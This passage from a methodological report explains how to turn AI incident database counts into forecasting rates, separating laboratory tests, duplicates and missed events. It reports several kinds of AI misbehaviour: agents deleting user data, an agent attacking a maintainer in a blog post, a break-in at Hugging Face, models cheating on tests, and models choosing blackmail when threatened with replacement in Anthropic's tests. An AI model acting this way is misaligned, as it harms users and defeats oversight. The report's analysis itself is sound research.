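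Twelve records are a weak basis for estimating the share in any other category. If they were a random sample from a larger set, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of safety tests would run from about 5 to 57 per cent. Self-harm cases often produce lawsuits and named victims, which bring real events into the news. An office agent that disobeys instructions seldom leads to either, which points to a higher laboratory share for loss of control. But almost anyone can test how a public chatbot responds to a suicidal message, so journalists and campaigners may publish an unusual number of such tests.

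### An audit that would settle the question

An audit would need a dated copy of each database, a broad search for candidates, and two people to trace and code every result with the sheet described earlier. The hardest part is finding the genuine records that a search misses.

A random check of rejected records doesn't help much here. Suppose the auditors read 300 of the records their search rejected and find no loss-of-control behaviour. They can be 95 per cent confident that the true proportion among the rejected records is below about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 1,500 rejected records is 15, which would be a serious omission if the search had found only 40. Reading every summary would be better, and AIID is small enough to allow it. At a minute each, one person could read about 1,800 incident summaries in 30 hours and pass on anything doubtful for tracing.

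AIM is too large for that, so the auditors would have to sample. Coding 100 randomly chosen candidates would give the laboratory share to within about 10 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The auditors should report separate counts for hypothetical and composite stories, tests that affected no outsiders, and tests that did, because an insurer and a regulator would exclude different records. They should also break the counts down by year, since a rising share of experiments could look like a rise in real events.

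### Reports from users on X

For *Scheming in the wild*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, used almost no news reports. Its researchers collected posts on X that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or an alarmed reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They were looking for AI systems that secretly pursued goals their users or operators didn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions.

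| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 required clear evidence, normally a transcript or screenshot, and misbehaviour had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Claude had instructions to penalise jokes, advertising and cases where users had deliberately provoked the model.

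The researchers also removed experiments. Claude had to flag any behaviour from a research evaluation or safety test and score it no higher than 5 unless the finding was exceptional. A score of 5 was enough for inclusion, so an experiment that Claude failed to flag could still enter the count. The researchers acknowledge that the flag is imperfect, but they tested the accuracy of the scores and not of the flag, so the number of laboratory episodes left among the 698 is unknown, though probably small.

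For that test, two experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on weighted kappa, the chance-corrected measure that the MIT tracker's validation study used. Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, which is good, but 52 selected posts can't show how many of the 698 incidents are false. Only about 0.5 per cent of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so if Claude had wrongly passed just one in a thousand of the posts that deserved a lower score, about 180 of the 895 reports, or a fifth, would be false.

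The threshold has an even larger effect. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubts about credibility. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182. None scored 9, and the only incident that scored 8 involved an agent that published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code.

Removing duplicates was also difficult. The emails that Summer Yue's agent deleted appeared in 112 of the 895 posts, which the researchers correctly counted as one incident. But their software had also merged six unrelated cases in which Claude deleted different users' data, and the researchers had to separate these by hand. They may have counted too many incidents in a group of five posts about the coding service Replit. They split the group into five incidents, although their own descriptions suggest that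 two posts were later reports of events already in the group and another was a round-up.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so greater public discussion explains only part of the increase. If the experimental flag worked reasonably well, more publicity for laboratory tests can't explain much of it either. The researchers suggest that the cause may be more capable models, wider use of agents, or a change in what people choose to report. OpenClaw, the software behind Yue's agent, came out during the period.

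The count has kept rising. CLTR now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which relies on user reports on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives 158 cases for June and 306 for July in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). OpenAI also announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so some users may simply have become more alert to misbehaviour.

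Even careful filtering leaves some bias. X has many software developers and AI enthusiasts, so the study probably over-represents coding agents. Employees often can't publish their company's transcripts, and some users don't recognise that an agent has deceived them. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, and the most serious cases were hard to distinguish from incompetence.

### A list that includes laboratory work

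In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, the evaluation group that ran the CAPTCHA test, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The catalogue excludes evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, but includes misbehaviour that appeared while METR was testing what models could do. For example, if a model cheats on a programming test, METR can list the case because the test was meant to measure programming ability.

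Eighteen of the 44 incidents came from METR's own capability evaluations, so at least 41 per cent were laboratory episodes. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these 24, though not all, occurred during real use. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

That 41 per cent depends partly on which cases METR chose to list. The group found more than 100 cheating solutions in its evaluations but listed only those it considered most interesting after a quick review. If it had listed 100 of them alongside the 26 cases from other sources, laboratory episodes would have made up 79 per cent of the list.

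The list is useful for studying how agents misbehave. METR judged that 25 of the cases combined overreach with deception, and that in 5 the agent took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs. But a forecaster shouldn't treat 44 as a count of failures in ordinary use, or the 41 per cent as an estimate of contamination in AIID.

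### When one record contains hundreds of events

Databases can also make a count too small by merging events. AIM has one record for the whole of CLTR's first study, so a count of AIM records would include the study's 698 incidents as one. The OECD titled the record *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. It has at least 15 articles attached, and AIM's software labelled it an incident because users had already suffered harm.

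The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) likewise summarises the July figures, more than 300 cases, in a single entry. Together, the two records cover about 1,000 incidents from ordinary use. The opposite happened with the Hugging Face break-in, where one event produced many duplicate AIM records.

Removing composite records can make the problem worse. Mengesha and colleagues had good reason to exclude composite stories from the self-harm count, since those stories contained no identifiable cases. But a forecaster who applied the same rule automatically would delete both AIM records and lose about 1,000 reported incidents. Before removing a composite record, it is worth checking whether the underlying study lists its cases individually. If it does, the forecaster can add them to the sheet, remove any that AIID or AIM already covers, and apply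 the same evidence standards to the rest.

### Whether missed events matter more

Under-reporting probably distorts the totals more than laboratory episodes do. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many real cases are missing from it.

In their self-harm study, they searched databases and also estimated how many conversations matched their question. They combined estimates of US chatbot use with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then applied OpenAI's test results for how often its models gave an undesirable reply. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2025. Even the top of the inflated database estimate, 110,025, is less than 3 per cent of that.

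The estimate of 4 million may well be too high, since OpenAI measured those replies on deliberately difficult conversations. Most of the conversations had no known consequence, so they would not have qualified as AIID incidents. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the true number would be 400,000, compared with six individual cases in AIID.

A rough comparison for loss of control supports the same conclusion. Atherton put only 11 of AIID's new incidents from May to July 2026 under the heading that covers agents. CLTR's observatory recorded 464 cases in June and July alone, about 42 times as many. If only 26 per cent of those scored 6 or more, as in the first study, about 120 would remain, or 11 times AIID's figure. The two collections have different standards, and many of CLTR's cases would fail AIID's harm test, but both gaps are much larger than the factor of 1.7 by which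 a laboratory share of 40 per cent inflates a count.

AIID's editors don't dispute the gap. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that people submit only some of the resulting articles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Very few of these can have an entry in AIID. Some probably happened in tests, though, so the figure can't be added to a count from ordinary use.

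Missed events are therefore very likely a bigger problem than laboratory episodes for estimating how often agents disobey people in everyday use. Forecasters still have to remove the laboratory episodes, because any correction for missed events would multiply them along with the genuine records. They also have to remove them when measuring trends. If databases missed the same proportion of real events every year, the growth rate would be unaffected, but a burst of published experiments could make incidents appear to increase when real events had not.

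The balance between overcounting and undercounting may also be different for severe events. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to capture dramatic, clearly AI-related harm much more often than slow or ambiguous harm. An agent that breaks into a well-known company is likely to attract heavy coverage and, in AIM, several records. Tests and duplicates may therefore distort a count of such events more than missing cases do, although METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

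## Turning a cleaned count into a rate

A forecaster needs four numbers to get from a set of database records to an estimate of how many events really happened:

- K is the number of records that match the question.
- c is the contamination share, the fraction of those records that describe no real-world occurrence of the event being counted.
- d is the average number of records per event, among the records left after cleaning.
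- s is the capture probability, the chance that a real event ends up in the database.

The cleaned count is K(1 − c) ÷ d. Dividing that by s gives the estimated true count.

### A worked example

Suppose a search for agents evading their operators returns 20 records over two years (the figures are invented). Half describe laboratory episodes that don't belong in the count, so c = 0.5. The other ten records cover five events, so d = 2.

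- Records left after cleaning: 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10
- Events: 10 ÷ 2 = 5
- Recorded events per year: 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5

A forecaster who simply divided 20 records by two years would get 10 a year, four times as many. But the database also misses events. If it captures only a quarter of them, s = 0.25 and the estimated true rate is

2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 10 events a year.

This result equals the naive figure. The match is a coincidence that occurs whenever s equals (1 − c) ÷ d, but it can easily look like confirmation that the raw count was right. The two figures would differ again as soon as laboratories published more experiments.

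The forecaster should calculate d only after removing the contamination, because a famous experiment may have far more duplicate records than a typical real event. In AIID, d should be close to 1. In AIM, it can be much higher, as with the Hugging Face break-in, or below 1 if one record summarises hundreds of incidents. In that case, listing the events individually is safer than relying on an average.

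### The chance of an event next month

If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is

1 − e^(−rate × time).

For one month, or a twelfth of a year, this gives:

- at 2.5 events a year: 1 − e^(−2.5/12) ≈ 19 per cent
- at 10 events a year: 1 − e^(−10/12) ≈ 57 per cent

In the example, 19 per cent is the chance of an event that the database will record, and 57 per cent is the chance of any event, recorded or not.

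Both figures look more precise than they are. Five events in two years are consistent with an underlying recorded rate of about 0.8 to 5.8 a year (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The 19 per cent could therefore reasonably be between 7 and 38 per cent, even if the forecaster has cleaned the records perfectly.

Events may also come in bursts, for example when one faulty update affects many customers. If the 10 events a year arrived in two bursts of five, the chance of seeing at least one in a particular month would be about 15 per cent instead of 57 per cent.

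### Which correction matters more

The table shows the estimated true rate per year for the same 20 records, with d fixed at 2.

| Contamination share | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 15 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |

Raising the contamination share from 0.25 to 0.75 divides the estimate by three. Lowering the capture probability from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies it by ten, and a range that wide is realistic for loss of control. Tracing the 20 records will establish the contamination share but not the capture probability.

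In most cases, the capture probability deserves more of the forecaster's time than coding the records, and the published estimate should include a range for it. The exception is a database made up almost entirely of laboratory episodes. If 18 of the 20 records are laboratory episodes, two genuine incidents remain, and miscoding one of them as a laboratory episode would halve the estimate.

### Estimating the capture probability

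One option is to borrow a figure from a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues did this for investment scams that use deepfakes. They multiplied the FBI's complaint figures by about 20 because surveys from 2005 to 2017 had suggested that only about 4.8 per cent of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. This turned roughly 42,000 complaints in 2024 into an estimated 850,000 victims. They rated their confidence in the harm estimate as low, which seems right given the size of the correction and the age of the surveys.

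A better method, where the data allow it, is capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists of the same kind of event. Suppose the database in the example holds five events, and a separate list compiled from companies' own disclosures holds eight. If two of those eight are also in the database, the database has captured

2 ÷ 8 = 25 per cent of them,

which implies 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 events in all. With lists this short, the result is fragile. One more match would lower the estimate to about 13 events, and one fewer would raise it to 40.

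*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this method to deaths at sea. It estimates that existing records include 53 to 72 per cent of fatal incidents and 62 to 81 per cent of deaths. AI incident databases are very probably less complete, because a shipwreck is much harder to overlook than an agent that misleads its user.

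The simple calculation also requires that an event's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. AIID and AIM don't meet this condition because they draw on many of the same news stories. Their overlap would be too large, so a forecaster who used it would overestimate the capture probability and underestimate the total number of events. But if nobody links two records of the same event, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large.

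In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) have already done much of the matching. They merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM by linking records that shared an article or an AIID number, then had a language model compare similar records dated within 45 days of each other. They told the model to keep doubtful pairs apart, because a wrong match erases an incident while a missed one leaves a duplicate. That is sensible for building a dataset, but it probably makes the measured overlap somewhat too small for capture–recapture.

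The merged set contains 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC combined, and 6,129 came from AIM.

2,872 ÷ 9,001 ≈ 32 per cent

Since all three databases miss some events, the combined capture probability of AIID and AIAAIC should be below 32 per cent, unless many of AIM's additions are duplicates or errors. The figure covers every kind of AI harm, so it is only a rough guide for loss of control.

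### When there are no confirmed events

A forecaster may want the rate of a narrower event, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server during ordinary use, and find no confirmed case in three years of records. The formula then gives a rate of zero, which would mean that the event can't happen.

Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting with a prior, a description of how likely each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the data. A common default is the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians derive from a mathematical rule so that the answer doesn't depend on whether they express the unknown as events per year or, say, years between events. For event counts, using it amounts to starting with half an event in no time at all. After three empty years, the estimated rate is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17 a year, and the chance of at least one event in the next year is

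1 − (3 ÷ 4)^0.5 ≈ 13 per cent.

With no real events in the data, the result depends heavily on that imaginary half event. Starting with one whole event would give 25 per cent, and starting with a hundredth of an event would give 0.3 per cent.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the same difficulty for proportions. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The upper limit for the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8 per cent, depending on which standard "noninformative" prior a statistician picks. They recommend using what doctors already know. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a prior based on that figure gives an upper limit of 0.11 per cent.

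Engineers who study equipment that has never failed have reached a similar view. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) classes the Jeffreys prior among the pessimistic methods and notes that using data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results. Suppose comparable agents have produced about one event every two years. A prior with that average and the same shape as the Jeffreys prior lowers the chance of an event in the next year to about 11 per cent.

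For AI agents, though, 13 per cent may well be too low, because the calculation assumes the next year will be like the previous three. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of an event next year |
|---|---|---|
| Use stays constant and the records are complete | 1 − (3 ÷ 4)^0.5 | 13 per cent |
| Use doubles every year | 1 − (7 ÷ 15)^0.5 | 32 per cent |
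| Only the latest year's agents resemble next year's | 1 − (1 ÷ 2)^0.5 | 29 per cent |
| The database captures a quarter of events | 1 − (0.75 ÷ 1.75)^0.5 | 35 per cent |

In the second row, the three empty years contain 1, 2 and 4 units of use, or 7 in total, and the coming year will add 8. The third row reflects a warning to researchers in Atherton and McGregor's guide for AIID that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. Three years without a recorded incident under one name may be one year of the current agent and two of a much less capable one. In the last row, three years of records that include a quarter of events equal only nine months of complete observation. Atherton and McGregor note more generally that a lack of records doesn't show that a sector or country has had no incidents.

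Each row above the usual 13 per cent depends on the forecaster's judgement, but ignoring these changes would probably be a worse judgement.

### Separating harm from exposure

A yearly rate depends on both how dangerous each use is and how much use there is. Mengesha and colleagues describe a way to separate the two.

The analyst first writes a question with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe. For loss of control, the question might be "Among tasks that companies give to coding agents (subject) in which the agent can change or delete files (opportunity), how many end with the agent ignoring an instruction to stop (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe)?" To write the question this way, the analyst has to decide early whether to count tasks, users or companies.

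The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports;
2. a combination of partial sources;
3. a range from experts, if the public figures can't support even a rough estimate;
4. abstention.

The analyst should abstain if the experts can't agree or if the top of their plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. Confidence in the final answer should match confidence in the weaker estimate. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it identifies the data somebody needs to collect.

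Their program for searching databases reports a trend in harm only if each period contains at least three full matches. The five events in the worked example would not meet this threshold, because at least one of the two years must contain two or fewer.

If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. Combining that with the direction of exposure gives four classes.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
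|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Self-driving cars show why the separation matters. Reported US crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the estimated distance driven more than tripled, to about 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, which puts the cars in the "mitigating" class.

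To allow for errors in the estimates, the analyst also gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random values from those ranges and classifies each draw. For the cars, with factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for mileage, "mitigating" received 91 per cent of the weight. For chatbots and self-harm, where the inputs were rougher, it received 59 per cent.

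The result for loss of control would be much less clear. Suppose the estimated true count doubles from 10 to 20 while the use of agents triples. Harm per use then falls by a third on the central estimates. But with an uncertainty factor of 3 for the counts and 2 for the amount of use, which both seem generous, the method puts about two-thirds of the weight on "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues had to abstain on a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms. Recorded breaches at those firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40 per cent, and no available source gave the number of attempted attacks. Data on loss of control have a similar gap. An agent that tries to evade its operators and fails will seldom appear in public records, so nobody outside the company can tell how many attempts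 there were.

### Users, tasks or agent-hours

Suppose a company's use of agents grows as follows (the figures are again invented).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control events | 10 | 30 |
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tasks | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Agent-hours | 2,500 | 200,000 |
| Events per 1,000 users | 10 | 15 |
| Events per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 0.15 |
| Events per 1,000 agent-hours | 4 | 0.15 |

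The risk per user rises by half, while the risk per task falls by 85 per cent and the risk per agent-hour by 96 per cent. All three are correct. An insurer who charges per customer needs the rate per user, but someone who wants to know whether the agents are behaving better should use the rate per task or per agent-hour.

Tasks are probably the best general choice of denominator, provided the forecaster counts only those in which the agent could do damage. But a task given to an agent in 2026 may be far longer than one from 2024. Agent-hours adjust for length but not for speed, since a faster model takes more actions in an hour and so has more chances to misbehave.

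User counts are the easiest figures to find. Mengesha and colleagues collected estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. But most loss-of-control questions concern agents, and these totals include people who only ask a chatbot questions. Companies rarely publish figures for tasks or agent-hours.

For software that anyone can download, public interest in the code can serve as a substitute denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one for deepfakes by adding up the stars that users gave to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It halves the weight of each star after 24 months to allow for abandoned tools. A forecaster could build a similar index for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, but it would be a weak measure, because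 starring a project takes little effort and is poor evidence of how often anyone runs the program. Abraham and colleagues interpret their results as reports relative to the availability of the tools, not as a measure of risk.

Laboratories publish denominators, but their rates vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006. The rates differ largely because the institute's agents had internet access by design and Anthropic's runs included many different tests. Since laboratory rates can differ this much, neither figure can be used to estimate the rate in a customer's office.

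Atherton and McGregor ask researchers who compare safety rates from AIID's counts to explain how the coverage is biased, as well as provide a denominator. If one company has twice as many incidents per user as another, its agents may be worse, or journalists may cover it more. The guide adds that a high count for a company may reflect a wide range of products or the way editors have applied labels. A company's count can also rise without any new incident when editors merge two names for it.

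### Trends and levels

Estimating a trend takes less information than estimating a level. If capture probability, contamination and duplication stay constant, they cancel when the forecaster compares two years. Mengesha and colleagues therefore have more confidence in trends than in absolute figures, as long as the analyst measures both periods by the same method.

A change in the capture probability, s, distorts estimates of both the trend and the level. Suppose the true rate stays at 10 a year, but s rises from 0.25 to 0.5 because journalists have become more interested in agents. Recorded events rise from 2.5 to 5 a year, so the true rate appears to have doubled. A forecaster who still divides by 0.25 will estimate it at 20 a year.

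Abraham and colleagues checked AIID against much more complete records for self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, AIID gained at most 4 incidents involving autonomous vehicles a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The difference in totals would not matter for a trend if the two series rose and fell together, but their correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at best.

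They also searched both series for sudden shifts and found five in the state's data and three in AIID's, only two of which coincided. AIID's data showed no shift in early 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing.

This comparison is the best available evidence on whether AIID can track a trend, and it is discouraging. It is imperfect, since many collisions are too minor to attract press coverage and a few of the AIID incidents took place outside California. Monthly counts of 0 to 4 are also very noisy, so yearly totals might show a trend more reliably. But AIID's records of loss of control are at least as sparse, and forecasters have no compulsory public reports to check them against.

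AIID's count of incidents was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues infer that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. However, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and could easily be due to chance.

Reporting delays can also create a false trend. The average delay for the self-driving incidents was 170 days, so the most recent months will usually show fewer incidents than occurred. Mengesha and colleagues therefore leave out the latest three months, but that may not be enough for events that emerge through lawsuits or internal reviews.

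The overall capture probability can stay steady even as the reporting of severe or minor events changes. In the study of migrant deaths, the share of unreported deaths stayed fairly stable over the years, but the researchers caution that large incidents may have become more likely to be reported while the average incident became smaller. Something similar could happen with agents if the press covers every major break-in but loses interest in deleted files. A forecaster with enough records should therefore calculate separate trends for severe and minor events.

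Some changes in reporting have a known date, such as the start of a new reporting law or the OECD's switch to a new classification method in November 2024. The safest approach is to avoid comparing counts from before and after that date. If both methods cover the same few months, the forecaster can use those months to link the two periods. For example, if the old method finds 4 events in those months and the new one finds 8, doubling the earlier counts makes them roughly comparable. Without an overlap, the forecaster may still be able to compare events that would have come to light either way, such as break-ins that the victims announced themselves.

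Even a reliable trend doesn't give a probability unless the rate itself is known. If the rate has doubled from 0.1 events a year to 0.2, the chance of at least one event next month is under 2 per cent, but if it has doubled from 10 to 20, the chance is 81 per cent.

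## Using the rate in a forecast

The right base rate depends on whether the question is about entries in a database or events in the world. To forecast the number of entries, use of the uncleaned count is appropriate, because future entries will probably contain much the same mixture of real events, laboratory episodes and duplicates. To forecast whether something will happen, the forecaster needs the cleaned rate, corrected for events missing from the database.

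### Forecasting entries

Good Judgment Open asked in *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) how many incident and hazard entries the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) would list for the healthcare, drugs and biotechnology industries from February to May 2026. AIM had listed 59 such entries for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025.

Forecasters should not remove anything from those totals. If a newspaper covers a laboratory test in which a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, AIM's software may well list the test as a hazard, and that entry counts towards the answer as much as one about an injured patient. A duplicate entry for the same test would count too.

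The simplest forecast assumes that the latest monthly count will continue. AIM listed 32 healthcare entries for May 2025, so four months at that rate would give 128. If the total grew by 75 per cent, as it had the year before, it would reach about 180. In one snapshot of the question, forecasters gave a 72.5 per cent chance to a total between 105 and 134, and 2 per cent to 165 or more.

There was good reason to doubt that the growth would continue. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, between the two periods, so unless it had already relabelled the 2024 entries, some of the growth may have come from the software. Anyone forecasting entries therefore has to consider factors unrelated to patients, such as whether the OECD plans to change its method again or whether relabelling could alter the total before the question resolves.

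Suppose the question had asked how many times AI would harm patients in those four months (the corrections here are invented). If 40 per cent of the 128 entries describe no actual harm, and each remaining event has 1.5 entries on average, AIM would record about 51 harmful events:

128 × 0.6 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 51

If AIM captures a quarter of such events, the true number is about 205. Both 51 and 205 would be bad answers to Good Judgment Open's question, and 128 would be a bad answer to the question about patients.

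Published forecasts can blur the difference between incidents and database records. *AI incident forecasting*, a LessWrong post about a winning hackathon project, predicts that "AI-related incidents" could increase 6 to 11 times within five years. The project built statistical models of the AI Incident Database (AIID), so they predict how many records it will add. Given the 233 incidents recorded for 2024, that increase would mean roughly 1,400 to 2,560 a year. AIID gained 148 records between May and July 2026, a pace of about 590 a year, and one editor does much of the work. Whether the forecast comes true may depend as much on AIID's staffing as on what AI systems do.

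### Forecasting documented events

Other questions depend on both the event and the evidence for it. Manifold's prediction market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* resolves to yes only if such an incident directly causes more than $100 million in damage in 2026 and someone documents it publicly by 31 December. Its listed sources include AIID, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, court documents, regulatory filings and major news outlets. The market's probability was 25 per cent in one snapshot.

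An incident that stays secret can't resolve this market to "yes", so the forecaster needs the rate of events that will become public before the deadline. To use invented figures, if the chance of a sufficiently damaging event is 10 per cent, and the chance that someone will publicly document its cause and cost in time is 60 per cent, the forecast is 6 per cent. The chance of timely documentation is lower for events late in the year, because an accident in December may take months to reach a court.

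The market's definition of loss of control is also broader than the one a forecaster might have used to code the records. It includes any AI system that operates in ways its developers didn't intend, so an ordinary software fault might qualify even if no agent evaded anyone. The definition doesn't exclude tests, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count if it did enough damage. The forecaster should therefore keep harmful connected tests in the count for this question.

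The background text on Manifold cites a 56.4 per cent rise in documented AI incidents, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024. These counts cover every kind of AI harm, including deepfake scams, so they are weak evidence about loss of control and weaker still about losses above $100 million. No case of that size has been confirmed, so the estimate will depend heavily on the forecaster's prior.

### Laboratory results as evidence

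A simulated test that harmed nobody shouldn't add to the count of real events, but its result can still inform the forecast. It measures how often a model misbehaves in one situation. To estimate what will happen in ordinary use, the forecaster also needs to know how often that situation arises:

expected events = number of tasks × share of tasks in which the situation arises × rate of misbehaviour in that situation

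The last figure is the rate in real use, which may differ from the rate in the test.

After its blackmail test on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran related scenarios on 16 models from several developers. In one version, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and was about to be replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement, no model misbehaved. Llama 4 Maverick never chose blackmail with the original prompt, but did so in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition to the prompt. A rate from this study therefore applies to a particular model and prompt.

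Suppose businesses give agents a million tasks a year, and a laboratory has measured an 80 per cent rate of blackmail in a situation like the one Anthropic tested. The table shows the expected number of blackmail cases a year under different assumptions, all of them invented.

| How often the situation arises | Tasks affected | Same rate as in the test (80 per cent) | A tenth of that rate (8 per cent) |
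|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 8 |
| 1 task in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1 task in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

Applying the 80 per cent directly to a million tasks would give 800,000 cases, which is absurd. But the more careful estimates still range from 80 cases a year to fewer than one a century. The biggest source of uncertainty is how often the situation arises, which the test doesn't measure. Companies could estimate this by searching their agents' logs for cases in which an agent learned it would be replaced and also had damaging information about someone.

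The cleaned records can then rule out some of the estimates. Suppose a database captures a quarter of such cases and has recorded none in two years. If the true rate were 8 a year, the database should have recorded about 4, and the chance of it recording none would be under 2 per cent (e^−4). If the true rate were 0.8 a year, that chance would be 67 per cent (e^−0.4). The higher estimate is therefore probably wrong, unless the capture probability is much lower than the forecaster thinks. This check only works if the forecaster has removed the laboratory episodes, because otherwise the same experiment would influence both the estimate and the records used to check it.

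Many people think tests like these exaggerate the danger, and the design of Anthropic's scenarios gives them good reason to. The company was looking for situations that would produce harmful behaviour. The fictional emails implied that colleagues had tried and failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. Few real offices would rule out every alternative like this. Anthropic itself thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would occur in the real world.

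A test can also underestimate misbehaviour. In another experiment, Anthropic told Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test, and Claude misbehaved more often when it had stated that the situation was real. Believing this may not have caused the difference, because those runs may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that behaviour will be milder in real use.

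The argument for treating tests as early warnings is that a situation that arises once in 100,000 tasks will come up often once businesses run billions of tasks. In the study Anthropic published in 2025, nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and they often disobeyed direct commands to avoid such behaviour. Anthropic knew of no similar case in real deployment at the time. By March 2026, users on X had reported an agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post after he rejected its code. The agent was acting against someone who had stood in its way, and no laboratory had set up the situation, though the attack wasn't blackmail.

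A forecaster can reasonably accept both arguments. The 80 per cent would be far too high as a rate per task, but in 2025 the lack of real cases was a poor reason to expect none. Test results are most useful for deciding which behaviours to look for and setting the prior. They can also help when a new model replaces an old one. If the new model misbehaves half as often in exactly the same test, the forecaster has some reason to lower the estimate for that situation, though not for others.

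### Where the counts end up

Many people probably first see these counts in a report or news article. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. It warns that AIID's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents, and that totals for past years can change. It also charts AIM's monthly incidents, which peaked at 435 in January 2026. The chart's data link selects only incidents, not hazards.

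The index's discussion of these counts doesn't mention safety tests or adjust for the growing use of AI. Leaving out the tests hardly matters here, because they make up only about 2 per cent of AIID, but growth in use matters much more. Stanford HAI also reports a survey with McKinsey that gives shares of organisations rather than raw counts. The share reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, but among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent.

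The survey and AIID measure different things, since many of AIID's victims are individuals whose cases no company would report. The survey also leaves out China. Even so, it doesn't support concluding from the 55 per cent rise that AI now causes trouble for a much larger share of the organisations using it, although some of those affected seem to be having incidents more often.

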